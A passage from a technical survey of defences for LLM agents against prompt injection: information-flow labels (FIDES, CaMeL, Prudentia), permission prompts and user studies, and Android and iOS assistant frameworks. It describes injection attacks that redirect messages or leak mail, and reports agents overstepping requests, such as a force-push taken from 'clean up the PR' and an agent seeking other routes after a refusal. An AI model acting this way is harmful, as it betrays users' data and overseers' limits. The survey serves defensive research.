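2. The planning model sends a question to a quarantined model: is there a meeting request? Software restricts the answer to yes or no.
3. The planning model looks at the answer. The answer is untrusted, but it is only one bit of information, which is too little for a hidden instruction. A policy can therefore allow the planning model to carry on.
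4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model copies the date, time and participants into fixed fields, which also stay hidden.
5. The planning model calls the calendar tool with the variable's name. FIDES replaces the name with the real details just before the call.

An attacker could still put a false meeting in the calendar. Instead of yes or no, the answer can also be a choice from a list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email. Julia could then decide which of these the agent does, but she couldn't add another action to the list.

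If a list isn't enough, the planning model can open the variable and read the whole email. The context then becomes untrusted, and the agent can no longer take actions that require a trusted context. FIDES agents can lose privileges by reading, as apps did under IPC Inspection. But a FIDES agent can finish its sensitive actions first or avoid reading the text.

### A fresh model for each document

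The quarantined model resembles the second copy of an app that IPC Inspection started for each request. In both designs, a component with few rights handles the untrusted input, so the main app or model keeps its own rights. Both designs skip this step when the main one would lose no rights by handling the input itself.

The approach suits models better than it suited apps. Some apps couldn't run as two copies, and copies of the same app shared files. A model keeps nothing from one call to the next except what the platform puts in its context, so the platform can start any number of separate instances. Each instance takes time and money but doesn't need a second copy of the user's data.

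The number of documents each instance reads also matters. If one quarantined model reads the whole inbox, a malicious message can change what the model reports about all the others. With a new instance for each message, a malicious message can corrupt only its own summary. A model that then combines the summaries also needs to be quarantined, because an attacker may have influenced the text it reads.

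The main difference between the two designs is that a restricted copy of an app could carry out the request itself, using whatever permissions it had left, while a quarantined model can only return a value. That value is still untrusted. Without the labels and hidden variables, the planning model would read it, and the injection would reach the planning model one step later.

### What the protection costs

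AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, makes it possible to compare several of these designs. It has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. Costa and colleagues tested agents that used GPT-4o. The attack counts below leave out cases that the benchmark had misjudged or that did no harm, and the last four columns show the share of tasks completed with no attack under way:

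| Design | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| One label for the whole context | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Untrusted results always hidden | 0 | 48.0% | 44.0% | 56.3% | 35.2% |
| FIDES | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The second row shows that the agent completed fewer tasks when labels spread, except in Travel, where many tools could run in an untrusted context as long as they didn't reveal anything private. FIDES recovered some of the lost tasks elsewhere, but still completed only about half on average, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent.

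Some of that loss came from GPT-4o mixing up variable names or reading untrusted data it didn't need. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES rose from 41% to 68% on the travel tasks. Other failures were intentional, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES is supposed to refuse to do.

In one banking task, the user wanted a new password if any recent transaction looked suspicious. FIDES hid the transactions' descriptions from the model, so the model judged by the amounts and dates, which were trusted, and changed the password because one payment was large. The model broke no rule, but it hadn't read the field most likely to explain the payment.

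The zeros in the table depend partly on how the data was labeled. AgentDojo doesn't come with labels, so the team marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, which guaranteed that the labels covered every attack in the test. In real use, someone has to decide which data to trust without knowing where the attacks will come from. The zeros also depended on the policy checks. With FIDES's variables but no checks, 21 attacks succeeded, because the model could open an untrusted variable and carry on as normal.

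*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than three simpler defences, with a fairly modest drop in completed tasks. Those defences were removing unneeded tools, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's instructions after it. Costa and colleagues also tested removing unneeded tools, which still let 20 attacks through.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that comparisons like the one in the table are unfair to the protected designs. An unprotected agent that handles real money usually has to ask a person before each important action. The benchmark counts the unprotected agent's tasks as complete without counting those interruptions, while a protected agent has to finish without help.

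The team therefore measured how many AgentDojo tasks each agent could complete without human approval, using OpenAI's o3-mini. An ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24.3%. An agent with one label for its whole context, which needed approval only when a policy check failed, completed 35.5%, and FIDES completed 50.1%. By this measure, labels let an agent do more on its own because they show which actions don't need a person's approval. This argument applies only if the user would otherwise be asked every time, not if they are willing to let an unprotected agent run alone.

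### Forbidding combinations of rights

Labels and interpreters require a new kind of agent. A simpler option is to decide before a session starts which rights an agent should never have together. Willison popularised one such rule in June 2025 under the name "lethal trifecta". An agent is in danger of leaking data if it has all of these:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send information out

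The theft requires an agent with access to private data, exposure to untrusted content that can carry the attacker's instructions, and a way to send the data to the attacker. Removing any one of these blocks the theft.

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, which Willison's *Prompt injection* series covered in November 2025, also covers actions that do damage without leaking anything. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in a single session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. If a task needs all three, the agent should be supervised.

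Phones had similar rules. Felt and colleagues mention Kirin, a 2009 system that advised against installing apps with certain combinations of permissions. XManDroid later applied such rules to groups of apps. Phone permissions describe what an app can do, but the new rules also depend on what an agent reads, which no Android permission covers.

An ordinary mail tool has all three parts of the trifecta by itself, because an inbox is private, strangers write to it, and the tool can send messages. For the umbrella question, the platform could leave out the sending function, as David C's advice would suggest. The weather tool would still send a place name to an outside service. If its code accepts any text as a place name, an injected instruction in an email could get the model to include private information in that text. The platform could prevent this by accepting only names from a fixed list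 of towns.

These rules are easy to understand, and a developer can apply them to existing tools, but they can block safe actions and permit harmful ones. They forbid an agent from reading mail and sending a reply in the same session, even if the user dictated the reply before the agent opened the inbox. A label check would allow this, since the context was still trusted when the agent sent the message. The rules would also let an agent with no access to private data read a malicious web page and post abuse on a public forum, because this involves only two of Meta's three properties.

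*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* covers the same trade-off more broadly, and all the patterns it describes deliberately stop an agent from handling arbitrary tasks. Its 11 authors came from organisations including IBM, ETH Zurich, Google and Microsoft, according to Willison's 2025 post on the paper. A company that needs an agent for one job may lose very little from this restriction, but a general assistant loses much of its purpose.

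### Successors from 2026

Kolluri and colleagues also built Prudentia, a successor to FIDES. In FIDES, the planning model isn't given the policies, so it may open a variable even when this will block a later payment. Prudentia gives the model each tool's requirements. Before opening a variable, the model must write down why it needs to and which tools it will call afterwards.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted text. Suppose an email lists ten jobs, each of which needs a sensitive tool. If the agent reads the email without an endorsement, it needs approval ten times. If the user endorses the email first, FIDES's label changes to trusted and the agent can do all ten jobs. This restores lost rights, as history-based access control did, but the user decides instead of a developer. It also makes Julia's request possible. But if the user overlooks an injection in an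 endorsed email, the injection gets the same trust as the rest of the email.

On AgentDojo, again with o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without human help, nine points more than FIDES. With the newer o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 versus 36.8 across all completed tasks) but completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% versus 75.7%. The researchers assumed that people would catch every harmful request they were shown, so no attack could succeed in this test.

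Prudentia did even better on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites. Attackers diverted an ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site, while Prudentia blocked every attack and never needed approval. But WASP's ordinary tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post. Neither required the agent to read untrusted text, so the benchmark didn't test the hardest problem for these designs.

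*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool for tracking untrusted text. It looks for text that the model has reworded, text that influenced a decision without appearing in the result, and text that returns later from an agent's stored memory. It found more of these flows than FIDES on a benchmark of 400 scenarios that Cai and Wen built themselves. NeuroTaint analyzes records after the agent has finished. Like TaintDroid, it can reveal a leak but doesn't stop one.

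Agent-Sentry, a narrower system, checks whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive arguments of a tool call, such as a payment's recipient. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) groups it with CaMeL, FIDES and NeuroTaint because all four check what influenced an action as well as what the action contains.

An agent can also lose rights when it finishes part of a task. Rashidi's review describes PORTICO, which gives an agent a temporary right for each part and withdraws it when that part is finished, leaving less for a later injection to misuse. The review also covers SEAgent, which tracks information passing between several agents and their tools to catch one agent using another as a confused deputy. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends CaMeL to groups of agents because an injection that one agent reads in a database can travel to the next in an ordinary message.

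In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature (Microsoft, 2026). Developers who use it still have to choose their tools with care, because CaMeL, FIDES and Prudentia all assume that the tools are trustworthy. The planning model treats tool descriptions as trusted text, so a malicious description could influence the plan before any labels apply.

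## Does asking the user for permission work?

Many defences for LLM agents, including IsolateGPT and Prudentia, rely on asking the user for permission. Prudentia's tests assumed that users would always answer correctly. Phones have relied on users' approval since the first version of Android, so there is plenty of evidence about how people respond to these requests.

### Lists that few people read

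Early Android phones showed a list of permissions before installing an app. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) tested whether these lists worked, using an online survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25. In both groups, about 17% looked at the permissions when they installed an app. In the laboratory, 10 of 24 people didn't know the list existed.

Each person in the survey also answered three questions about what particular permissions allow. Only 3% got all three right. Android's headings misled some respondents. The permission to make phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and 27 people thought it let an app charge their credit card, almost as many as the 30 who thought it let an app place calls.

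Some people had learned to ignore the list. Three of the laboratory participants said they used to read it but had stopped, and one had gradually stopped worrying about location because so many apps requested it. At the time, about 90% of apps triggered a list.

The lists did help a minority. A fifth of the laboratory participants could describe in detail a time when permissions had made them cancel an installation. Felt and colleagues suggested that these people could protect others by writing app reviews. Reviews don't work for an agent's requests, because the agent composes each request for one user at a particular moment.

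### Requests that users would have refused

A prompt that appears while an app is running gives the user more context, since they can see what the app is doing. iOS already used such prompts, and Android adopted them in 2015. But the prompt usually appears only the first time an app requests a permission.

For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people modified Android phones to use for a week. The phones recorded each time an app used a permission. Afterwards, the participants looked at screenshots of what they had been doing when an app used one of 12 sensitive permissions, and said whether they would have blocked that use.

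Thirty of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one request, and together they would have blocked 149 of 423 requests (35%). In about half of these cases, they thought the app didn't need the data for what it was doing. Under Android's rules at the time, they had already accepted all of these permissions at installation.

About three-quarters of requests came when the user had no sign that the app was running, mostly because the screen was off. A person might let a weather app use their location while looking at the forecast, without learning that the app keeps checking it while the phone is in their pocket. Asking the user every time was also impractical, because apps used the 12 permissions about once every 20 seconds.

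A later field study followed 131 people for an average of 32 days and occasionally prompted them when an app used a sensitive permission. They wanted to block 60% of the requests. The two studies sampled requests differently, so their figures can't be compared directly, but in both, people objected to a lot of access that Android allowed.

### Grants that need less judgement

Several later changes to phone permissions address these problems. A grant that applies only while the app is in use prevents most access that the user can't see. A one-time grant keeps a decision made in one situation from applying to others. Phones also automatically withdraw permissions from apps the user has forgotten. These changes don't make prompts easier to understand, but each limits the damage from a hasty answer.

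User-driven access control, which Franziska Roesner and colleagues proposed in 2012, removes the permission prompt. The operating system provides buttons, such as a camera button, that developers can place in their apps. When the user taps the camera button to take a picture, the app gets access to the camera for that picture only.

The photo pickers on Android and iOS use the same idea:

1. The user taps "attach photo" in a mail app.
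2. The app asks the system to open the picker. The system draws the picker itself, and the app can't see the photos in it.
3. The user picks a photo.
4. The system gives the app that photo and no others.

With a photo picker, the user chooses a photo because they want to send it, and the system can infer from that choice which app needs access, to what, and when. The user doesn't have to predict what the app might do with a whole photo library. If a picker opens unexpectedly, the user can close it. But pickers don't suit continuous access, such as location during a run, and they can't stop an app from misusing the chosen photo.

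### Why an agent's requests are harder to judge

Most agents still use permission prompts. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang et al., 2025) explains why neither kind of phone prompt, at installation or during use, fits agents well. A permission list at installation requires the developer to know in advance what the app will need, but an agent works this out during the task. Prompts during use suit phone apps because each app needs only a few resources and the user is already tapping through its screens. An agent may need many pieces of data for one request, and the user may not be watching.

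The requests are also less predictable. A location prompt means much the same in every app, but an agent can write a new command each time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it lets the script run whatever code it contains. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports the paper examined. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

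Even a clear permission prompt may leave out the most important fact, which is where the details of the action came from. In the attack on the umbrella question, a prompt could show that the mail tool was about to send the day's messages to a particular address. If the user had asked for a summary to go to a colleague, the prompt would look almost the same. The user might notice an unfamiliar address, but wouldn't know whether it came from their own request or from the forecast unless the platform tracked its origin, as CaMeL does.

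A series of individually acceptable steps can also lead to a result the user would have refused. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this with a permission prompt that connects the proposed action to earlier ones and shows their combined effect.

Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. A phone app without the location permission can't get the location from the location service however often it asks, but an agent can look for another way to do the same thing. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, had refused several requests and then watched the agent try a different approach. They couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit they had tried to set.

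### How often people approve

By August 2026, users of Claude Code were approving 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By contrast, they rejected 39% of the plans it presented. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic therefore had an outside company run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

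Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in the session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, which uses a classifier to review actions in the user's place, blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful. The decline during a session is still worrying, because they had no more at stake at the start than at the end.

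In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent doing everyday tasks. In a simulated day, the agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and left the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the user. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

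The first group blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions, the second 53.9% and the third about 40%. The table shows how often people approved four of the seven actions when a prompt appeared:

| Unrequested action | User decided every action | Model screened actions first | User wrote rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
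| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |

The rules did little because people mostly avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of the unrequested actions when prompted. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, users approved 133 at the time.

Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since a user might welcome a call to the airport. The last column leaves out people whose rules already covered the action. Yan also added participants to the third group after the random assignment, which weakens the comparison between groups. But even in the first group, about a third of people let the agent permanently delete a file when nobody had asked it to.

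These people caught far more than Anthropic's testers did. They saw plain descriptions instead of commands, had only 18 decisions to make, and faced an unrequested action in more than a third of them. A rare dangerous command among dozens of safe ones is harder to spot and is probably closer to a real attack.

Many developers have stopped reading permission prompts. About half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules that let some commands skip the prompt, and these rules were often broad enough to allow almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic review they could barely see or control. In Claude's chatbot, for example, the "Needs approval" setting sometimes let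 the agent create an email draft without asking.

### Predicting the user's answer

If people's answers are predictable, a platform could answer for them. Wu and colleagues, several of whom also built IsolateGPT, recruited 205 people to train an imaginary assistant. Participants read requests for help, such as booking a flight, and decided which personal data the assistant could share with each tool. They could allow or refuse sharing permanently, or have the assistant ask again next time.

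The prediction system combined an LLM, which read a person's earlier decisions, with a recommendation method that looks for people who made similar choices. It correctly predicted 85.1% of 7,563 decisions, but it would have shared 15.2% of the items that users had refused to share. When it answered only if it was confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it handled just 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user.

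People had granted access in about 69% of these decisions, so a system that always granted access would have been right that often. For users with no past decisions, the prediction system was right slightly less often, at 66.9%. The test also included only permanent choices, leaving out cases where people wanted the assistant to ask again, which may be the hardest to predict.

Copying people's decisions is also a problem because nearly all the participants shared some data that the task didn't need. When they wrongly believed a piece of data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. A system that learns from these choices will repeat them, including when a malicious tool asks for a passport number it doesn't need.

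### Offering a choice of scope

A prompt that offers only "allow once" or "always allow" forces people to choose between constant interruptions and giving a tool too much freedom. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built ConLeash, which offers choices in between. Suppose an agent wants to search a sales folder for prices:

1. ConLeash works out what the call would read, where the output would go, how sensitive the data is and what the call would change.
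2. It offers the user several limits, such as this file only or the whole sales folder.
3. The user picks the folder. Later searches inside it run without a prompt.
4. The agent tries to search the user's whole home directory. This goes beyond the limit, so ConLeash asks again.

Users can also set bans in plain language, such as never sending strangers files from outside a project. ConLeash turns these into rules that ordinary code enforces, and it follows data from one call to the next, so compressing a file doesn't get around a ban.

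On 984 test sequences, ConLeash allowed 98.3% of the calls that the user's earlier approvals covered and caught 99.4% of those that exceeded them. An LLM wrote the sequences, so the team also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers. ConLeash caught 278 of the 291 calls that exceeded an earlier approval. Claude Code's auto mode caught six of the 291, but it looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves, and many of these calls may have been harmless. One call that was probably harmful deleted a folder in a different project from the one the user had opened.

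ConLeash still uses an LLM to describe each call, which took 4.69 seconds on average and sometimes led to mistakes. It can't express a limit such as "for today", and it assumes the servers aren't malicious.

In a study with 16 people, 13 said they normally used "always allow" just to get rid of prompts. Participants chose it for 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with an ordinary interface, but each choice in ConLeash covered only a limited area. All but one participant preferred ConLeash. The study was small, and it measured choices and opinions, so it doesn't establish how often people would refuse a harmful request.

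### Taking the grant from the task

Users have often said what they want before a permission prompt appears, so a platform could infer the permission from their request. With *AC4A* (2026), a user can type a request to grant access to their calendar for July. An LLM turns it into a formal permission, which the user can check and change before it takes effect. The system can also infer permissions from a description of the task.

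A platform that works out permissions from the user's words alone, before the agent reads any mail or web pages, has a security advantage over one that prompts later, because text from a stranger can't widen those permissions. Auto mode uses a similar precaution. Its classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations, so neither of those can influence its decision.

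People leave a lot unsaid, which makes it hard to tell what they have permitted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an early version of its classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, but mistakenly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, it treated one user's request to "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to a project's code) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the project's recorded history.

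A permission derived from a task should also end with the task. Michael and Roesner found that only six of the 21 research systems they surveyed clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. They couldn't find a way to withdraw folder access within the Claude Cowork app, and old sessions kept their access when the user reopened them. In AC4A, removing a permission may change nothing if another covers the same data, and the user has to keep track of these overlaps.

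### Can a sentence work like a picker?

A typed request can grant permission as precisely as a tap. If the user says "Email the summary to Ana" and has only one Ana in their contacts, the platform can allow one email to her address and nothing else. The user names Ana because they want to email her, just as they pick a photo because they want to send it. Ordinary code should look up her address in the contacts, because a model might take it from a malicious email.

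Other requests leave out a detail that the platform can help fill in. Anthropic describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to somebody else. A picker would have worked well here, because the platform could have listed the user's own jobs and given the agent the right to cancel whichever one the user selected.

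This is better than a prompt only if the platform builds the list from its own records. If the model writes the labels or preselects an entry, an attacker who has influenced the model can influence the list, and the user is again approving a suggestion. The list also has to be short enough for the user to recognise the right entry.

This approach doesn't help when the user leaves the choice to the agent. Someone who asks an agent to do whatever Julia's email requires, or to find and book a good hotel, hasn't chosen the actions or the hotel. The platform can open a picker once the agent has narrowed down the options, but the user delegated the task partly to avoid such interruptions. The platform can also set limits that don't depend on the final choice, such as a maximum price.

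### Confirming only what the user can't undo

If people's attention is limited, a platform could save it for actions with permanent effects. Auto mode partly does this. It lets Claude edit files in the current project without a check, because developers can review and reverse those edits, and focuses its checks on actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts also tell users whether they could recover from an action. Fewer prompts should reduce fatigue, and the decline that Anthropic measured over a session suggests that this would help.

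But a platform can't always tell which actions are permanent. Yan tested an LLM that used tools' descriptions to sort them into categories such as deleting or sending. If a user had banned a category, the LLM would have missed 14% of the tools that belonged in it, even though the descriptions were honest. A tool's developer could also write a misleading description.

An agent can do lasting harm without making a permanent change. Reading a private message alters nothing, but if the agent later passes the message on, nobody can undo the disclosure. A rule that forwards all new mail to a stranger is easy to delete, but the stranger may have weeks of mail by the time the user notices the rule.

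People also approve permanent actions, as with the deleted timesheet. Platforms can reduce these approvals by making more actions reversible, for example by moving deleted files to a bin or holding an email for a few minutes before sending it. Users then have a second chance to catch a mistake, but only if they check what the agent has done before the time runs out.

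## How do phones now let AI assistants call apps?

Google and Apple have begun to let AI assistants call functions inside other companies' apps. The apps stay in their sandboxes, but one model reads what they return and chooses the next call, so the makers of the two sandboxes now face the same problem as LLM platforms.

### Android apps as tools

Android's system for this is AppFunctions, which works on Android 16 (2025) and later. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* presents it as the phone's equivalent of MCP tools, with each app acting like an MCP server on the device. A notes app might offer one function that lists notes and another that creates them. A call goes like this:

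1. The developer marks the functions that assistants may use. The comments above them in the code, which normally only programmers read, can serve as their descriptions.
2. Google's software library lists the functions in a file inside the app. Android reads the file and adds the functions to an index.
3. An assistant such as Gemini searches the index and gets the functions' details.
4. The assistant chooses a function that suits the user's request and fills in the arguments.
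5. Android wakes the app if necessary and passes it the call. The app runs the function and returns the result.

As with intent filters and MCP tools, the developer writes the description, which may be misleading. But unlike the developer of a remote MCP tool, an app developer can't change the description without releasing an update, because the file containing it is part of the app's signed package. Each function also has an identifier that is unique on the phone, which avoids the confusion that can arise between two MCP tools called "search".

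An app normally offers its functions through an exported service. Carelessly exported components caused many of the attacks on Android apps, but this service must require a permission that keeps other apps out. The news site Android Authority reported that only a system process can connect to it. A game therefore can't contact the notes app's service directly, as it once could contact the receiver in Settings.

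### Who can call the functions

An assistant needs the permission EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS to call another app's functions. Users can't grant it to an app they have downloaded. In early versions of Android 16, only system apps with the assistant role could get it, which in practice meant the Google app. A later change opened it to privileged system apps in general. That change appears in a copy of Android's code kept by e Foundation, which develops its own version of Android.

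*Update AppSearch visibility for EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission* (MingWei, 2025) added a requirement that Android recognise a caller as a valid agent before the caller can see functions in the index. According to Google's *AppFunctionManager*, an assistant can find functions only in apps that Android's visibility rules let it detect.

These checks keep malicious apps from calling functions, but they don't help if someone tricks an approved assistant. The assistant is then a confused deputy that may have access to dozens of apps.

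By default, Android gives the assistant "always allow" access to an app at installation, unless the app's developer has declared support for asking the user at the time of use. Google does this for compatibility, and users can restrict the access later in the settings. The default is weaker than the permission lists on early Android phones, which users at least had to accept.

If an app supports asking the user for consent, that consent can last for a whole session. Google's *AppInteractionSession* suggests starting a session when the user gives the assistant a task, so that the user needn't approve the same app twice. The session ends after a time limit. During the session, the assistant keeps its access even after reading a stranger's email, whereas under IPC Inspection it would lose some.

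From Android 17 (2026), an app no longer learns which assistant is calling it. According to Google's *android.app.appfunctions*, the app receives an empty name, and Google advises developers to make their functions behave the same for every caller. Researchers such as Backes and colleagues had wanted to give receiving apps more information about senders, but many developers would never have checked it. Android now checks the caller for them, and the assistant's name wouldn't have shown whether a prompt injection caused the call.

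AppFunctions is still experimental. As of May 2026, Google was testing the connection between AppFunctions and Gemini privately with selected developers, and only some apps and assistants could use the whole system. The software library was still in alpha in November, when *An on-device agent for BikeShare using the ML Kit GenAI agent API* (O'Reilly, 2026) used it.

Some functions already work for ordinary users. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) describes asking Gemini on a Samsung Galaxy S26 for pictures of a cat from Samsung Gallery, then sending them in a text message. Gemini could also use calendar, notes and task apps on phones from several makers.

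### The noodle recipe

One of Google's examples for developers involves two apps. The user asks the assistant to find the noodle recipe in Lisa's email and add the ingredients to a shopping list:

1. The assistant calls the mail app's search function with the words "Lisa noodle recipe".
2. The mail app returns a list of matching emails. This is where untrusted text enters the model's context.
3. The assistant picks out the ingredients.
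4. The assistant calls the shopping list app's function with the ingredients as its argument.

The text may not even come from Lisa. The function searches for words as well as senders, so a stranger's email that mentions Lisa and noodles could also match. Suppose that such an email contains an injection. It might add a false ingredient, or it might try to get the assistant to call another function, such as one that sends a message. Android's checks would treat the two attacks like this:

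| Check after the email arrives | False ingredient | Call to another function |
|---|---|---|
| Does the assistant hold the permission to call functions? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it have access to the receiving app? | Yes, for the user's own task | Often, because of the default |
| Is the function turned on? | Yes | Yes, if the app offers it |
| Are the arguments in the right format? | Yes, since any text can be an item | Yes, if the model fills them in correctly |

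The second check can stop an attack if the user has blocked the assistant from the messaging app or has to approve its access. The other checks do not depend on where the instruction came from.

CaMeL's design would suit this request, because the user has named both the source and the destination. Its planner could write the whole plan before any model read the email. An attacker might still get an unwanted item onto the list, but couldn't add a call to the messaging app. Google's guide leaves the choice of functions to the assistant and doesn't require this separation between planning and reading. Google's *Android’s Agentic Future* says the company is building new safeguards against prompt injection into Android for when Gemini acts on a user's behalf.

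### When the assistant uses the screen

Most apps don't offer functions to assistants yet. Google therefore has a second system, Computer Control, in which the assistant operates an app through its screen as a person would. Google's *Android Computer Control* describes the process:

1. An assistant that the phone's maker has pre-installed asks for a session with up to six apps. It needs a privileged permission, and Android allows only one session at a time.
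2. Android asks the user to let the assistant control those apps.
3. Android runs the apps on a virtual display in the background. The assistant takes screenshots, decides what to do, and simulates taps, swipes and typing.
4. The user can take over at any point, and the assistant can hand over control for a step such as confirming a payment.

This gives the assistant less access than an accessibility service, which can read and control apps across the whole phone. But within an approved app, the assistant reads whatever appears on the screen, including reviews and messages from strangers. It also isn't limited to a list of functions, so an injection could lead it to press any button it can reach.

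App developers also have less say under Computer Control. With AppFunctions, they choose what to offer. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* describes the pre-installed assistant as in control under Computer Control, which works without the developer changing the app. Mayrhofer and colleagues' model for Android normally required the user, the developer and the platform to consent to an action. Computer Control asks the user for consent and relies on the platform, but needs no new agreement from the developer.

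Gemini's screen automation, which uses Computer Control, started in March 2026 with six food and ride apps. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, found the full list of permitted apps, which Google sends to phones from its servers. On November 12 the list contained 114 apps, up from 106 two days earlier, and test versions of Android had another 20. Gemini couldn't automate apps that were missing from the list, such as the Indian delivery service Swiggy. Some listed apps, including Microsoft Word, didn't work yet either.

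Each entry on the list combines an app's package name with its signing certificate. A malicious copy of a food app can use the same name, but it can't produce the original developer's signature, so the list avoids the weakness of Android's custom permissions. The list also requires Google to approve apps one by one, much as Apple does. The certificate shows that a food app is genuine, but it doesn't verify the text from restaurants and customers that the app displays.

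Google says Gemini starts automating only when the user tells it to, and works only in the apps the user allows. Google has also designed it to ask before making a purchase. While it is working, users can watch its progress, and a notification they can't dismiss stays at the top of the screen.

Siddiqui tried this by asking Gemini to order food through the Indian app Zomato. Gemini navigated out of an unrelated settings screen, searched for the restaurant, chose the dish and portion size, and added the order and a free dessert to the cart. It then stopped and left the payment to Siddiqui. This was a single order with no attacker involved. Confirming purchases protects only against unwanted spending. Google's supported tasks include buying and selling products, and a message to a buyer or seller could reveal private information without any payment.

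### Work profiles and activity records

Many companies set a firmer boundary by putting their apps in an Android work profile, separate from the employee's own apps. Android Enterprise says that assistants in the personal profile can't access or automate apps in the work profile. A prompt injection in a personal email therefore can't get the assistant to open the company's mail app, even if it fools the model. Administrators can also turn automation off, although Bayton notes that phones fully managed by a company allow it by default.

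Android 17 also adds ways to see and limit what assistants do. Google's *AppInteractionManager* describes settings screens that control each assistant's access to each app. *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (Mehta, 2026) reports a new "Agents" page in an August test version of QPR2, an update to Android 17. The page was meant to list agents that can read information or act inside apps, but it was still empty. *Android 17 QPR2 is here* (Bonggolto, 2026) reports that the finished update came out on November 10.

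Google has also promised a page showing which assistants were active in the last 24 hours and which apps they used. It wasn't available when Mehta tried the August version. Android's code for the history behind this page, also in e Foundation's copy, records the assistant, the app it contacted and the type of interaction.

If the noodle email had made the assistant use a banking app, a user who checked such a page within a day could have noticed. A false ingredient on the shopping list would be harder to spot, because the user expected the assistant to use both the list and the mail app, and a record that two apps interacted doesn't show whose text caused it.

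### How Siri calls apps

Apple's equivalent of AppFunctions is App Intents, a framework that lets developers offer their apps' actions to Siri and other parts of iOS. (Android's intents are unrelated.) Apple also publishes schemas, standard definitions of common actions such as deleting photos or creating a timer. In iOS 27 (2026), an action that uses one of these schemas becomes a tool for Siri's model.

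Apple's *Secure your app*, a session from its 2026 developer conference, explains the risks using an invented social network for tea drinkers called Loose Leaf. The app's assistant organises tea parties by reading the user's calendar and friends' posts, then ordering tea. Apple treats the calendar and the posts as untrusted, because anyone can send the user an invitation and a "friend" can post anything.

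According to Apple, an injection can have two effects:

- **Data poisoning** changes an action's parameters. The user asks the assistant to message their mother, and the message goes to the attacker.
- **Action poisoning** changes which action the model takes. The user asks for a summary of an email, and the model opens the attacker's web page with the email's text included in the address.

Action poisoning and data poisoning need different defences. Removing the tools that a task doesn't need can prevent action poisoning, but it doesn't stop an attacker from redirecting the message meant for the user's mother, because sending it to her requires the same tool as sending it to the attacker. To catch that substitution, the platform has to check the recipient or where the address came from. The false ingredient in the noodle recipe is also data poisoning, though much less serious.

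Apple calls solving indirect prompt injection "an active research area" and advises developers to assess and reduce their app's risk. It cites Willison's lethal trifecta but broadens the third part from sending information out to any action with side effects, such as deleting a photo or unlocking a door.

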